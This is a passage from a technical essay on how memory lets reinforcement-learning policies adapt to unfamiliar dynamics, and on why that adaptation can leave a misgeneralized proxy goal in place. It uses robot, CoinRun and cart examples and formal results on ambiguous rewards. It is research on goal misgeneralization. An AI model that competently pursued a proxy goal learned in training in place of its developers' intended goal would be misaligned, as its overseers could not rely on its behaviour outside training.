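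The researchers measured some of what the memory contained by training a small separate network, called a probe, to judge from the hidden state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was little better than guessing at the start of an episode but rose quickly to over 80 percent. Accuracy for the cube's mass reached only 50 to 60 percent, perhaps because mass matters less to the task. Another probe sorted cube sizes into eight classes. Its uncertainty fell from 3 bits, the level for pure guessing, to about 2 bits within five seconds and then stayed there, so the stored estimate was fairly coarse.

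On the block task, the size probe's accuracy after 4.8 seconds rose with the variety of training, from 0.68 to 0.75, 0.79 and then 0.83. This is consistent with the idea that variety makes it worthwhile to learn about the environment during the episode. But the policies with more variety had also trained for longer (less than a day for the first and almost two weeks for the third), so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of training time.

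Akkaya and colleagues call this meta-learning, by which they mean only that the policy updates its belief about the transition probabilities *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), the chances of each next state given the current state and action. The policy received its goals as inputs throughout, and the experiments did not test whether it could learn anything about them.

*Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation* (Song, Mavalankar and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that performs a similar adaptation explicitly. During deployment, it learns a model of the new dynamics, and in each state it picks the action whose predicted next state is closest to the one the old policy would have produced in the old environment. Song and colleagues prove that the adapted policy can recover the trajectories of the training environment if, for every old action, some new action has nearly the same effect.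 (The cart does not meet this condition when its gain is close to zero and its pushes are limited.) The algorithm does more than update a memory, because it fits a new model, but the theorem gives recovery an exact meaning, which is that the system passes through the same states as before through different actions.

### Unfamiliar cars and damaged robots

Later studies tested policies on dynamics further from those of training. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) sorted the roughly 500 cars in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 by how unusual they were, trained on the more ordinary 80 percent, and tested on the rest. During training, an expert policy receives the car's true parameters and compresses them into a short code. A second network learns to produce the same code from the last 50 observations and actions. On the test cars, the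 policy relies on this second network instead of the true parameters. SPARC trains both networks at once, while an earlier method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), trains them one after the other.

The percentage of unfamiliar cars that completed a lap was as follows:

| Policy's input at test time | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100 |
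| Observation and raw history | 92.6 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| Observation and history (RMA) | 97.1 | 78.0 | 100 |
| Observation and history (SPARC) | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100 |
| Observation and true car parameters | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 |

SPARC did at least as well as the memoryless policy on every track. But raw history lowered the success rate on Grand Valley, and RMA lowered it on the Nürburgring. On Catalunya the memoryless policy already finished with every car, so memory could not raise the success rate. Even the policy that received the true parameters did worse than the memoryless one on two of the three tracks. A correct estimate of the dynamics is apparently not enough if the policy has never learned to handle values that extreme.

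Grooten and colleagues also trained simulated walking and running bodies in wind, then tested them over twice the range of wind speeds. For a two-legged runner, SPARC raised the average return from 5,725 without memory to 10,018. For another body, Walker2d, it made almost no difference (2,528 against 2,496), and raw history reduced the return to 1,535.

In *PrivilegedDreamer*, Byrd, Crandell and colleagues (2025) added an explicit estimator of the hidden parameter to DreamerV2, an agent that learns a recurrent model of its environment and trains inside that model. The estimates came within 5 percent of the true value after a few steps. The new agent's mean score over five simulated tasks was 669, compared with 473 for DreamerV2. DreamerV2 already had memory, so the improvement came from training part of that memory to hold the parameter.

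Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that had no memory here, averaged 469. However, in two of the tasks the destination depends on the hidden parameter, so the score also reflects whether the agent knows where to go. In one, a robot arm must move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right. Over the other three tasks, PrivilegedDreamer averaged 706 and Soft Actor-Critic 625, a much smaller gap. In one of these, throwing a ball at a goal, Soft Actor-Critic clearly won, by 946 to 789. Byrd and colleagues point out that the policy has only a few steps in which to estimate the ball's mass. They also drew all the test parameters from the training ranges, so the results don't show how the algorithms perform under dynamics outside them.

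The kind of memory also matters. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a policy on randomly generated robots and tested it in simulation on ten real designs it had never encountered. On a 0-to-1 scale of progress towards a goal, it scored 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. A simpler recurrent network with the same training scored 0.37. LocoFormer can use up to about 18 seconds of experience, including earlier attempts that ended in a fall. In a demonstration on a physical robot, the researchers locked one knee, which had never happened in training, and the robot kept walking on its other three legs.

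In most of these studies the dynamics stayed fixed during a test episode. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, changed a simulated four-legged robot's joint limits or load partway through. A separate network estimated the new values from the last 20 steps, which span 0.4 seconds. It converged within that time, by which point the window contained only data from after the change. Longer windows improved accuracy up to about 50 steps, after which the gains shrank or reversed. On a real 15.7 kg robot, the system kept walking with a fully locked leg and with an added load of 5 kg, while the policies without adaptation failed. The load was within the range of masses used in training.

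How often the dynamics change can matter too. *DADP* (2026) describes a policy trained on a simulated walker whose friction stayed constant within each episode. The policy scored 4,100 under those conditions and between 4,105 and 4,348 when friction rose steadily, fell steadily or took a new random value every 50 steps. When friction alternated between the two ends of the range every 50 steps, the policy scored 3,772, about 8 percent below its score with constant friction.

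More memory can make a robot policy perform worse. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) compares policies on tasks where the present state is enough to choose the right action. A policy with 120 steps of history did significantly worse than policies with 16 steps or none. A longer history probably gives the network more accidental patterns to fit.

### When the present state reveals the dynamics

Memoryless policies did surprisingly well in several of these tests. One reason may be that the present state often contains evidence of the hidden dynamics, so a policy can respond to them without remembering anything. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure how much is left for memory to add. Their predictive headroom is the average improvement in predicting the next state that would come from knowing the hidden parameter θ as well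 as the current state *s* and action *a*:

headroom = E[*D*(*T*_θ(· | *s*, *a*) ‖ *T̄*(· | *s*, *a*))]

Here *T*_θ is the true distribution of the next state, and *T̄* is the best prediction available to someone who sees *s* and *a* but not θ. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse predictions are when they use the second distribution but the first is correct. The average is over the situations the agent encounters. The headroom is zero if knowing θ would not improve a prediction made from *s* and *a*.

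In the main example, an agent moves around a small walled grid while a hidden wind, constant within each episode, sometimes blows it an extra cell. Averaged over all grid positions, with every wind treated as equally likely, knowing the wind is worth 0.871. Weighting positions by how often the agent visits them lowers this to 0.620, partly because the agent spends time against walls, where the wind cannot move it further. But an agent in the eastern corner is probably there because of an east-going wind. Once the prediction accounts for which winds are likely at each position, knowing the wind is worth only 0.077. The agent's position already provides most of the information, so the variation in hidden wind between episodes does not by itself show that the task requires memory.

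The same thing can happen with the cart. Suppose it always starts at 0 and the first push is always 10. It then stands at 10*b*, so its position reveals the gain, and a rule without memory can make use of this:

*u* = (10 − *x*)/(*x*/10), with a push of 10 when *x* = 0

From this start, the rule makes the same pushes as the adaptive rule, so if the pushes can be any size, it also reaches 10 within two steps for every nonzero gain.

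Suppose *b* = −0.5 and someone shoves the cart from 10 to 4. Its position no longer reflects the gain, so the memoryless rule behaves as if *b* were 0.4, pushes by 15 and sends the cart to −3.5. The next push takes it past the target to about 15.8, and after that it moves further away at every step. The adaptive rule still has −0.5 in memory and returns the cart to 10 with one push. Whether memory widens the basin here therefore depends on whether the test distribution ν includes shoves.

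Smirnov and colleagues found a similar effect when they interfered with the state. Resetting the agent to a random cell and direction every ten steps raised the headroom in the wind example from 0.078 to 0.411, and resetting it every two steps raised it to 0.723. In a second environment, where a hidden point attracts a moving mass, resetting only the position raised the headroom by 28 percent, while resetting the velocity too raised it by 324 percent. Much of the evidence was therefore in the velocity. Headroom can also be low because the parameter matters little. In a grid where actions failed with a hidden probability, knowing that probability was worth only 0.062, even before any adjustment for the agent's visits.

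They collected these data from agents that acted at random, and they trained no policies. A trained policy would visit different states, so its headroom could be higher or lower. One that corrected for the wind would not drift into the corner, so its position might give less information about the wind. Headroom also concerns predicting the next step, and a small improvement in prediction could still matter a great deal for choosing an action. The figure of 0.077 therefore shows that varying the dynamics is not by itself a test of memory, but it doesn't show that memory was unimportant in the robot experiments. In Peng and colleagues' task, the memoryless policy could see the velocities of the arm and the puck, which may have given it some information about the friction. The robot-hand probes raise a similar question, since the positions of fingertips around a cube already give some indication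 of its size.

Varied training can also widen the basin without the policy inferring anything about the dynamics. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, changed the dynamics during training episodes and then tested the policies under fixed dynamics. In a car-racing task, policies that received no information about the dynamics scored 104 with ordinary training and 592 with the best of the changing schedules. The improvement came from training variety, but researchers who added variety and memory together could easily have credited it to memory.

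A more direct way to isolate the role of memory is to erase it from a policy that has it. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) describes such a test in robot air hockey. When puck tracking was cut off for 400 milliseconds, the policy saved 96.0 percent of shots, but only 50.2 percent if its memory was also erased at the start of the blackout. This test removed observations but left the dynamics unchanged. Akkaya and colleagues did change the dynamics, but they erased the memory in some runs and resampled the dynamics in others. Resampling the dynamics and then repeatedly erasing the memory would have shown how much of the recovery depended on memory.

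*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) shows mathematically that no single memoryless linear controller can stabilize certain collections of linear systems, although one that uses a short history can. The cart with gains of both signs is similar, since every fixed *k* fails for gains of one sign. The restriction to linear controllers matters because the rule that read the gain from the cart's position was also memoryless, and it worked until someone moved the cart.

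## Why can adaptation leave a wrong target in place?

If training had taught the robots in those experiments a proxy target, they would probably have kept pursuing it as they adapted to new dynamics, for two reasons. First, reward cannot favor the intended target over a proxy that coincides with it throughout training. Second, training across many environments teaches a policy to infer from its history whatever varied between episodes. The target did not vary, so the policy would probably not have learned to infer it.

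### Why reward does not choose between the targets

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the point about reward in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The paper is mainly about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but one of its lemmas applies to training in general. They describe training by an environment, a utility function *U* that the developers reward, and a set *S* of training conditions. The environment is ambiguous between *U* and another utility function *Ũ* if, under every condition in *S*, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. *Ũ* substantially diverges from *U* if, under some condition, every policy that is optimal for *Ũ* does very badly by *U*.

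In this formalism, an agent is a map from conditions to policies, so it already has a policy for every change in the environment. It is robustly capable on *S* if its policy is optimal under every condition in *S*. Suppose the training environment is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *Ũ*, and training may produce any agent that is robustly capable on *S*. According to the lemma, training may produce an agent that competently pursues *Ũ* under new conditions while performing very badly as measured by *U*.

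The proof uses an agent that is optimal for *Ũ* under every condition, inside or outside *S*. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for *U* throughout training, so training may produce it. Because of the divergence, it performs very badly on *U* under some condition outside *S*. The agent responds perfectly to every change in the dynamics, so it has the widest possible basin around its target, but its adaptability does nothing to correct that target.

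In the example of the cart with an unknown gain, *U* rewards reaching the marker and *Ũ* rewards reaching 10. The marker was always at 10 in training, so the same policies were optimal for both. Drawing the gain from the whole range between −3 and 3 would have added conditions to *S*, but the ambiguity would have remained because the marker would still have been at 10 in all of them.

Friedl and colleagues contrast this with an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Under that theorem, an agent that performs optimally under enough changes to its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure. But the theorem takes the agent's utility function as given. Robust performance therefore requires the agent to get the dynamics right, but not to have the goal its developers intended.

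The lemma shows only that training *may* go wrong. It assumes that the developers have no grounds for ruling out any capable agent, and it gives no probability that the agent will learn the proxy. In practice, a given network and training algorithm tend to learn some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Researchers call these tendencies inductive biases. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy depends on simpler features, or when the agent achieves it more often and so gets more frequent guidance.

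Their other experiments fit this. In one, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Reward had never favored color over shape, so the preference came from the network and the algorithm. In another, an agent earned reward only for opening chests. Each chest used up a key, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, though it could use only half of them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such preferences across more than 100 training procedures.

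A wrong target can persist even if it sometimes differs from the true goal in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that if the two differ only rarely, a policy that pursues the proxy is still approximately optimal. If the marker stood somewhere other than 10 in one training episode out of a thousand, a policy that always went to 10 would still earn 99.9 percent of the possible reward. Langosco and colleagues observed something similar in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, the agent kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

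### What a policy learns to infer from its history

In meta-learning, the designers draw a hidden parameter θ for each episode, reset the network's memory, and do not reveal θ to the network. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this leads to something like Bayesian inference. Consider a network that predicts the next observation *x*ₜ from the earlier ones, written *x*₍<ₜ₎. Many values of θ could have produced the same earlier observations. Over all the training episodes that begin this way, the next observation has the distribution

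*P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎) = Σ_θ *P*(*x*ₜ | θ, *x*₍<ₜ₎) *P*(θ | *x*₍<ₜ₎)

Bayes' rule gives the same prediction when the prior, the probability of each θ before any evidence, equals that θ's frequency in training. A network with the smallest possible average error must make this prediction, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. Its memory has to hold whatever features of the history affect the prediction.

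Suppose that in each episode the designers toss a coin whose chance of heads they have drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the best estimate of the chance of another head is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the memory only has to store two counts. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM on this task, and its memory states formed a lattice much like a table of those counts. But if every coin in training had been fair, the best prediction would be one half even after twenty heads in a row, and remembering earlier tosses would not have improved the network's predictions.

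In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four tasks of choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They could calculate the best possible strategy for each task, and after training, the networks' behavior was almost indistinguishable from it. They also learned a mapping between the networks' memory states and those of ideal agents, which follow the best strategy. The ideal agents could reproduce the networks' outputs well, but the reverse was not always true, perhaps because the networks stored unnecessary details such as the order of observations. On the slot machine tasks, even untrained networks often had memory states that mapped well onto the ideal ones, so the evidence from behavior is stronger there than the evidence from memory.

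This result holds only if the network can represent the best strategy and training finds it. RL² is a standard method that trains a recurrent policy, which receives its past actions and rewards as inputs. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that RL² reached the ideal on simple slot-machine tasks but improved only slightly on several simulated walking tasks before it stopped learning. For robots, then, the Bayesian account describes what training pushes towards, but training may fall some way short of it.

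### A goal that never varied

The same reasoning can include the goal. Let *g* be the target that earns reward in an episode and *h*ₜ the history of states and actions up to time *t*. An ideal Bayesian's joint probability for the dynamics and the goal is

*P*(θ, *g* | *h*ₜ) ∝ *P*(θ, *g*) ∏₍ₖ<ₜ₎ *P*(*x*ₖ₊₁ | *x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, θ, *g*)

The product includes the probabilities of the environment's responses to each action *u*ₖ, but not the probabilities of the actions themselves. Ortega and colleagues explain that the agent chose its actions without knowing the hidden parameters, so the actions are not evidence about those parameters. A policy therefore does not learn that 10 was the right place to go merely by going there a hundred times.

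If training never rewarded some goal *g*\*, then *P*(θ, *g*\*) is zero for every θ. Multiplying zero by other numbers gives zero, so the probability of *g*\* stays at zero whatever the agent observes. Suppose a lamp beside the cart's track is lit independently at each step, with probability 0.9 if the correct position is 4 and 0.2 if it is 10. In training the correct position was always 10, so the lamp was only noise. Now the correct position is 4 and the motor is wired backwards. The first push reveals the gain. The lamp is then lit ten times in a row, which is about 3.4 million times more likely if the correct position is 4 than if it is 10, but the agent's probability for 4 is still zero.

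If 4 had a prior probability of one in a thousand instead of zero, five steps with the lamp lit would raise that probability to 65 percent, and ten would raise it to 99.97 percent. An ideal agent would therefore go to 4 after a few steps. But a policy that ignored the lamp would lose at most a thousandth of the available reward in training, so training might never teach the network to use the lamp, and the small prior would then have the same effect as a prior of zero.

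Observations often contain no evidence about the goal, as with the cart's movements. If training drew the gain and the correct position independently, observing these movements leaves the probability of each goal at its prior value. Only an observation that depends on the goal could change that probability, as the reward would if the policy observed it.

The zero-prior argument is partly an analogy, because a network need not represent a prior over goals. If the target never varied during training, training did not push the network to represent it as uncertain, and the target may be fixed in the weights, as 10 is fixed in the cart's rule. Updating the memory then does not change the target, because the memory does not contain it.

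Bayes' rule also leaves the posterior undefined when every hypothesis gave the observation zero probability. If the policy can see the marker, a marker at 4 is such an observation, since the marker was at 10 in every training episode. "Go to the marker" and "go to 10" are both Bayes-optimal for the training distribution, so the theory doesn't predict which one the policy will follow. Ortega and colleagues note that a network's response to inputs it never saw in training depends on how it generalizes. The outcome therefore depends on inductive biases, as it does when the coin is in the middle of a CoinRun level.

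Networks can also go beyond their training prior. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to infer a linear function from up to 16 examples. With up to about 64 different functions in training, a network made predictions like those of a Bayesian model whose prior contained only those functions, and it did poorly on new ones. Above a threshold between about 16,000 and 33,000 functions, its predictions came close to those of the best method for all linear functions, including ones with zero probability in training.

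This may explain how a policy can adapt to unfamiliar dynamics and still keep its old target. Randomized training includes thousands of different dynamics, much like training on many functions, but it may include only one target. When training includes only one function, the ideal predictor ignores the examples and always applies that function. The comparison is loose, since predicting numbers differs from controlling a robot, but it suggests that generalization along one dimension depends on variety along that dimension during training.

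In *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) tested memory-based policies on goals that had zero probability in training. In their simplest task, the agent started at the center of a circle and had to find a goal on the edge. Training goals all lay in one quarter of the circle and test goals in another. A score of 0 means that the policy matched an untrained network, and a score of 1 means that it matched a policy trained from scratch on the new goal. RL² scored −0.49, and VariBAD, a related method that trains a separate network to infer the task, scored −0.20. Both did worse than an untrained network even though their inputs included a reward that depended on the distance to the goal. When the researchers also let the weights change, the scores rose to 0.52 and 0.91. The scores do not show whether the policies were heading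 for the old quarter of the circle or failing in some other way.

### Adaptation protects a correct target too

The argument so far applies whether the target is right or wrong, so adaptation is not evidence of a bad target. Engineers have good reason to want adaptation.

The claim is conditional on training having produced the proxy. Suppose training does so with probability 20 percent, with or without memory. Under the earlier test with a deadline and limited pushes, the cart's original fixed rule reached its target for 13 percent of gains and the adaptive rule for 96 percent. The chances of each outcome are then as follows:

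| Outcome | Fixed rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cart reaches the intended target | 10.4% | 76.8% |
| Cart reaches the proxy | 2.6% | 19.2% |
| Cart reaches neither | 87.0% | 4.0% |

Adaptation greatly reduces the number of failures. Before adaptation, nearly all failures were cases of reaching no target, but most of those that remain are cases of reaching the wrong one.

The assumption that memory leaves the 20 percent unchanged could be wrong in either direction. Memory might make the intended target easier to learn, for example if the agent has to remember where it last saw the coin. It might also allow new proxies, such as returning to wherever the last coin was. The CoinRun agents had no memory, so their behavior doesn't show which effect is larger.

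### When adapting to the dynamics also moves the target

A more serious objection is that a network may not keep its target separate from its knowledge of the dynamics. The cart's adaptive rule does keep them separate: the target is the constant 10 and the estimated gain is *b̂*. Suppose that training used only a gain of 1 and the controller learned a slightly different rule:

*u* = 10 − *x*/*b̂*

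When *b̂* = 1, this rule is the same as the original, *u* = −(*x* − 10)/*b̂*, so the two would have earned the same reward. If the true gain is −0.5, the first push of 10 from 0 moves the cart to −5, and the estimate becomes −0.5. The next push is 10 − (−5)/(−0.5) = 0, so the cart stays at −5. In general, the cart comes to rest at 10*b* instead of 10, because the rule's target moves with the learned gain.

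But the target has not moved towards the marker, which this rule also ignores. Entanglement may stop a policy from reaching its proxy, but there is no reason to expect it to lead the policy to the intended target instead. Training with varied dynamics also discourages this kind of entanglement. If training had used many gains with the marker at 10, the rule would have earned reward only when the gain was 1, and training would have favored the rule that keeps the target fixed. Reward provides no such pressure outside the range of dynamics used in training.

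Training can also deliberately link the target to the dynamics, as in the robot-arm task where heavy objects went left and light ones went right. The ideal policy then changes where it moves an object as it learns the object's mass. If someone later wants a heavy object on the right, a better estimate of its mass only makes the policy more likely to move it left.

The risk is hard to rule out in a recurrent network. Xiong and colleagues note that when a task is unfamiliar, the memory may not encode it properly, or the fixed weights may not interpret the memory correctly. Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the goal out of the memory, as Peng and colleagues did by sending it through a separate branch of their network. The robots that kept doing their tasks with added loads or locked joints provide some evidence that targets can survive adaptation, but several of their policies received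 the goal as an input throughout.

### Inferring the target from recoveries

A policy that recovers from many disturbances is clearly tending towards something, but the recoveries may fit several targets. For the CoinRun agent, three candidates are to move right as far as possible, to reach the end wall, and to reach the place near the end where the coin used to be. Different disturbances separate different candidates:

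| Change to the level | Move right | Reach the wall | Reach the coin's old place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | Stops at the end | Stops at the end | Stops at the end |
| Permeable end wall | Runs through it | Stops at the wall | Stops beside the wall |
| Extra permeable wall halfway | Runs to the end | Stops halfway | Runs to the end |

An agent could recover on many kinds of slippery floor without showing which target it has. If the agent runs through the permeable end wall that Langosco and colleagues used, that rules out two of the candidates at once. Had the agent stopped, separating the remaining two would have required the extra wall halfway along. Other candidates still fit a run through the wall, such as moving away from the starting point. Starting the character near the right-hand end, with open space on both sides, would help to test that one.

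The calculation that Langosco and colleagues use to judge whether behavior is goal-directed comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. It can also compare candidate goals. For each one, it assumes that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, and it averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If the agent moves on a grid in four directions, and only one direction is best at each step, then a path of *T* steps with *m* mistakes has probability

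*p*(τ | *R*) = (1/3)ᵐ / [(*T* + 1) × *C*(*T*, *m*)]

where *C*(*T*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* steps out of *T*. Multiplying this by the prior probability of each goal, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the probability of each goal after seeing the path.

Suppose a path goes 30 steps right to a wall. "Move right" and "reach the wall" both explain it with no mistakes, so no number of such paths would change the odds between them. If the path then continues for ten steps through the wall, those ten steps are mistakes under "reach the wall", and the odds shift towards "move right" by a factor of about 50 trillion. One well-chosen test can therefore identify the right goal when any number of ordinary successes would not, provided that the right goal is on the list of candidates.

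Whether an agent produced the path at all is a separate question. In Orseau and colleagues' grid, a device chooses its next move from its last move and the type of cell in front of it. Averaged over all such devices, ten consecutive moves to the right in open space have probability 1/286. Under the agent explanation, with four equally likely goals and one straight ahead, the same moves have probability at least 1/44. An observer who starts with even odds between the two explanations should then put the probability of an agent at about 87 percent. With a hundred possible goals and still only one straight ahead, that falls to roughly 20 percent. The behavior is the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends partly on the observer's assumptions. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and they regard a thermostat as a borderline case because it is about equally simple to describe as a rule or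 as a goal.

Recoveries under changed dynamics favor the agent explanation. The memoryless rule that coped with both wirings of the cart's motor failed once someone shoved the cart, and recovering from shoves under both wirings is hard for any rule of this kind. But these recoveries don't help distinguish "go to 10" from "go to the marker" as long as the marker stays at 10.

Orseau and colleagues also allow for an agent that changes its goal partway, with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. Langosco and colleagues left this out of their grid test. A test of whether adaptation moves the target would need a similar allowance, because without it a policy that began by heading for 10 and ended at −5 would look like an agent making mistakes.

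## Does feedback during deployment correct the target?

The cart's adaptive rule measures how far each push moves the cart, but not how well the cart is doing. One objection is that an agent that can learn about its motor could presumably also learn that it keeps arriving at the wrong place, if its observations included some sign of this. The objection is correct for some agents, and a small change to the cart shows why.

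### Finding the marker from the reward

Suppose the controller sees a reward at each position,

*r* = −(*x* − *q*)²

where *q* is the position of the marker, the intended target. One reading leaves two possibilities. If the cart is at 0 and the reward is −16, the marker is 4 away, at either 4 or −4. A second reading from a different position settles which. Subtracting the readings at *x*₀ and *x*₁ gives

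*r*₀ − *r*₁ = (*x*₁ − *x*₀)(*x*₀ + *x*₁ − 2*q*)

and solving for *q* gives

*q* = (*x*₀ + *x*₁)/2 − (*r*₀ − *r*₁)/(2(*x*₁ − *x*₀)).

Suppose the marker is at 4 and the gain is −0.5. The controller initially assumes a target of 10 and a gain of 1, so it pushes by 10 and the cart moves backwards to −5, where the reward is −81. The gain estimate becomes −0.5, as before, and the formula gives *q* = −2.5 + 6.5 = 4. The next push is −(−5 − 4)/(−0.5) = −18, which moves the cart forward by 9 to the marker. Under the old adaptive rule, the cart would have gone to 10 and stayed there, with a reward of −36 at every step.

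The same memory that widened the basin of the proxy now widens the basin of the intended target, except when the cart starts at 10. The controller then pushes by zero, so both readings come from the same place and the formula divides by zero. The reward of −36 gives the distance to the marker, 6, but not the direction. To determine the direction, the controller would have to move the cart away from the position it treats as the target.

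The rule also depends on knowing how reward falls with distance, so a policy must have learned this relationship to interpret its reward correctly. Suppose the reward is −|*x* − *q*| instead, with everything else the same. After the first push, the formula gives −2 rather than 4. The cart moves to −2, then to −3, then back to −2, where it stops, still 6 short of the marker.

If the marker had been at 10 in every training episode, training would not have taught it this. The formula would have returned 10 every time, so a rule that used the reward would have made the same pushes as a rule that ignored it. With noisy readings, ignoring the reward would have been better. If each reading has a random error of about 1, two readings taken 5 apart locate the marker to within about 0.14, but two taken 0.1 apart locate it only to within about 7. A rule that relied on such close readings would sometimes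 have moved away from the right place.

### Policies that learn to use reward

Many policies do not receive reward as an input. Designers often compute it inside a simulator and need it only to adjust the weights. For example, neither the CoinRun agent nor Peng and colleagues' robot arm received it.

RL² (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), the method for training recurrent policies mentioned earlier, does give the policy its past rewards. It groups episodes into trials. Within a trial, the environment stays the same and the network keeps its hidden state from one episode to the next. Each new trial starts with a new environment and a reset hidden state. Training maximizes the reward over the whole trial, so the policy can get more total reward by using the first episode to find out where the reward is.

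This is an early example of in-context reinforcement learning. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as adapting to an unfamiliar task with fixed weights, by choosing each action based on the current state and a growing record of past states, actions and rewards.

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on slot machines with several arms and redrew each arm's chance of paying out for every trial. With ten arms and 100 pulls, the network collected 83.5 on average. Random pulls collected 49.9, and the Gittins index, a strategy mathematicians designed for such problems, collected 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the Gittins index did clearly better, collecting 463.7 to the network's 438.9. Duan and colleagues also trained a network to find a target in a maze. The target stayed in one place for all the episodes in a trial but moved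 between trials, so the best strategy was to search in the first episode and go straight to the target in the next.

In both tasks the network had to use its reward because the best arm, or the target's position, changed from trial to trial. Duan and colleagues write that the agent has to adapt "as long as different strategies are required" in different environments. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) explains that if a single model can solve all the training tasks, the learner can ignore the data it was supposed to adapt to, and it then adapts poorly to new tasks. A single model, "go to 10", solves all the cart's training tasks.

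A little variation may not be enough. In *Connect the Dots* (2026), a minimal example has an agent that sees a pair of numbers (*z*₁, *z*₂), either (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6), and earns *z*₁ for action 1 or *z*₂ for action 2. The log-odds that it chooses action 1 are

*w*₁*z*₁ − *w*₂*z*₂ + (*b*₁ − *b*₂).

The weights *w* let the agent's choice depend on what it sees, while the biases *b* favor one action regardless. The paper proves that a standard training algorithm produces a policy that responds to the numbers if the two pairs are balanced well enough in training, and a fixed preference for one action if they are too unbalanced. In the unbalanced case, responding to the numbers adds little reward. If the first pair comes up 95 percent of the time, always choosing action 1 earns 0.59 on average, and choosing correctly every time earns 0.60. If the proportions are then reversed, the fixed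 preference earns 0.41.

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested trained networks under a similar imbalance, using a slot machine with ten arms and 100 pulls. The odd-numbered arms paid better 95 percent of the time in training, and the even-numbered arms did in the test. "Pull odd arms" was therefore a good proxy for "pull the arm that pays" during training, and the networks were given the reward from every pull. RL² did well on machines like those in training but could not adapt when the even arms paid.

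The researchers' method, Algorithm Distillation, did adapt. They first ran an ordinary learning algorithm on many tasks and recorded everything it did, from its first attempts until it had learned each task. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. During a test, the transformer chooses actions based on its own history instead of a recorded one. In the slot machine experiment, the source algorithm was UCB, which adds a bonus to the estimated payout of rarely tried arms and pulls the arm with the highest total. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, including when the even-numbered arms paid.

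This is probably because UCB doesn't initially favor odd arms. It also tries the even ones and stops choosing arms that don't produce reward, so a network that predicts its actions has to learn to respond to reward in the same way. RL² learned only from reward, and during training, trying the odd arms first produced more reward.

A control experiment supports this explanation. Laskin and colleagues trained another transformer only on the records of experts that had already finished learning. These records contained rewards but no examples of a learner changing its behavior in response. This transformer did poorly on both kinds of machine. In a second environment, a dark room with a hidden goal, the researchers gave both transformers the history of a partly trained policy. The one trained on experts continued at about the same level, while the other improved until it was close to optimal.

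All of these networks had memory, so the comparison varies how a policy learned to adapt, not whether it can. It still seems to be the closest anyone has come to varying memory and a proxy together. The full experiment would train policies with and without memory on tasks with and without a misleading proxy, but nobody seems to have run it.

A policy that has learned to use reward can still use it unreliably. Zhang and colleagues report that networks trained by Algorithm Distillation sometimes lose much of their return mid-test. Performance also depends on the design of the memory. *METTA* (2026) describes a newer memory for in-context learning and tests it on simulated robot-arm tasks. On task families absent from training, its success rate was up to about 40 percent higher than other methods', and it generalized much better than RL².

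### The agent that followed its guide

An agent from DeepMind had memory and could observe its own reward, but it still kept to a wrong target. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) placed the agent in a simulated three-dimensional world with colored spheres. The agent earns 1 point for entering the next sphere in a secret order and loses 1 for entering a wrong one, which then counts as a new starting point. The first sphere it enters always earns a point. The order is a loop that the agent may follow in either direction.

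With four spheres there are only three possible loops, and with five there are twelve, so an agent could find the right one by trial and error. But it is easier to follow the agent's partner, a scripted bot that visits the spheres in the correct order. The agent gets no reward for staying close to the partner, but following it brings the agent to the right spheres.

The researchers call the agent MEDAL-ADR, after the ingredients of its training:

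- *M* is for memory, an LSTM.
- *E* is for the expert partner.
- *D* is for dropout, which means that the partner disappears for parts of the episode.
- *AL* is for attention loss, an extra training signal for predicting where the partner is.
- *ADR* is for automatic domain randomization, the method from the robot hand that widens the range of training conditions as the agent improves.

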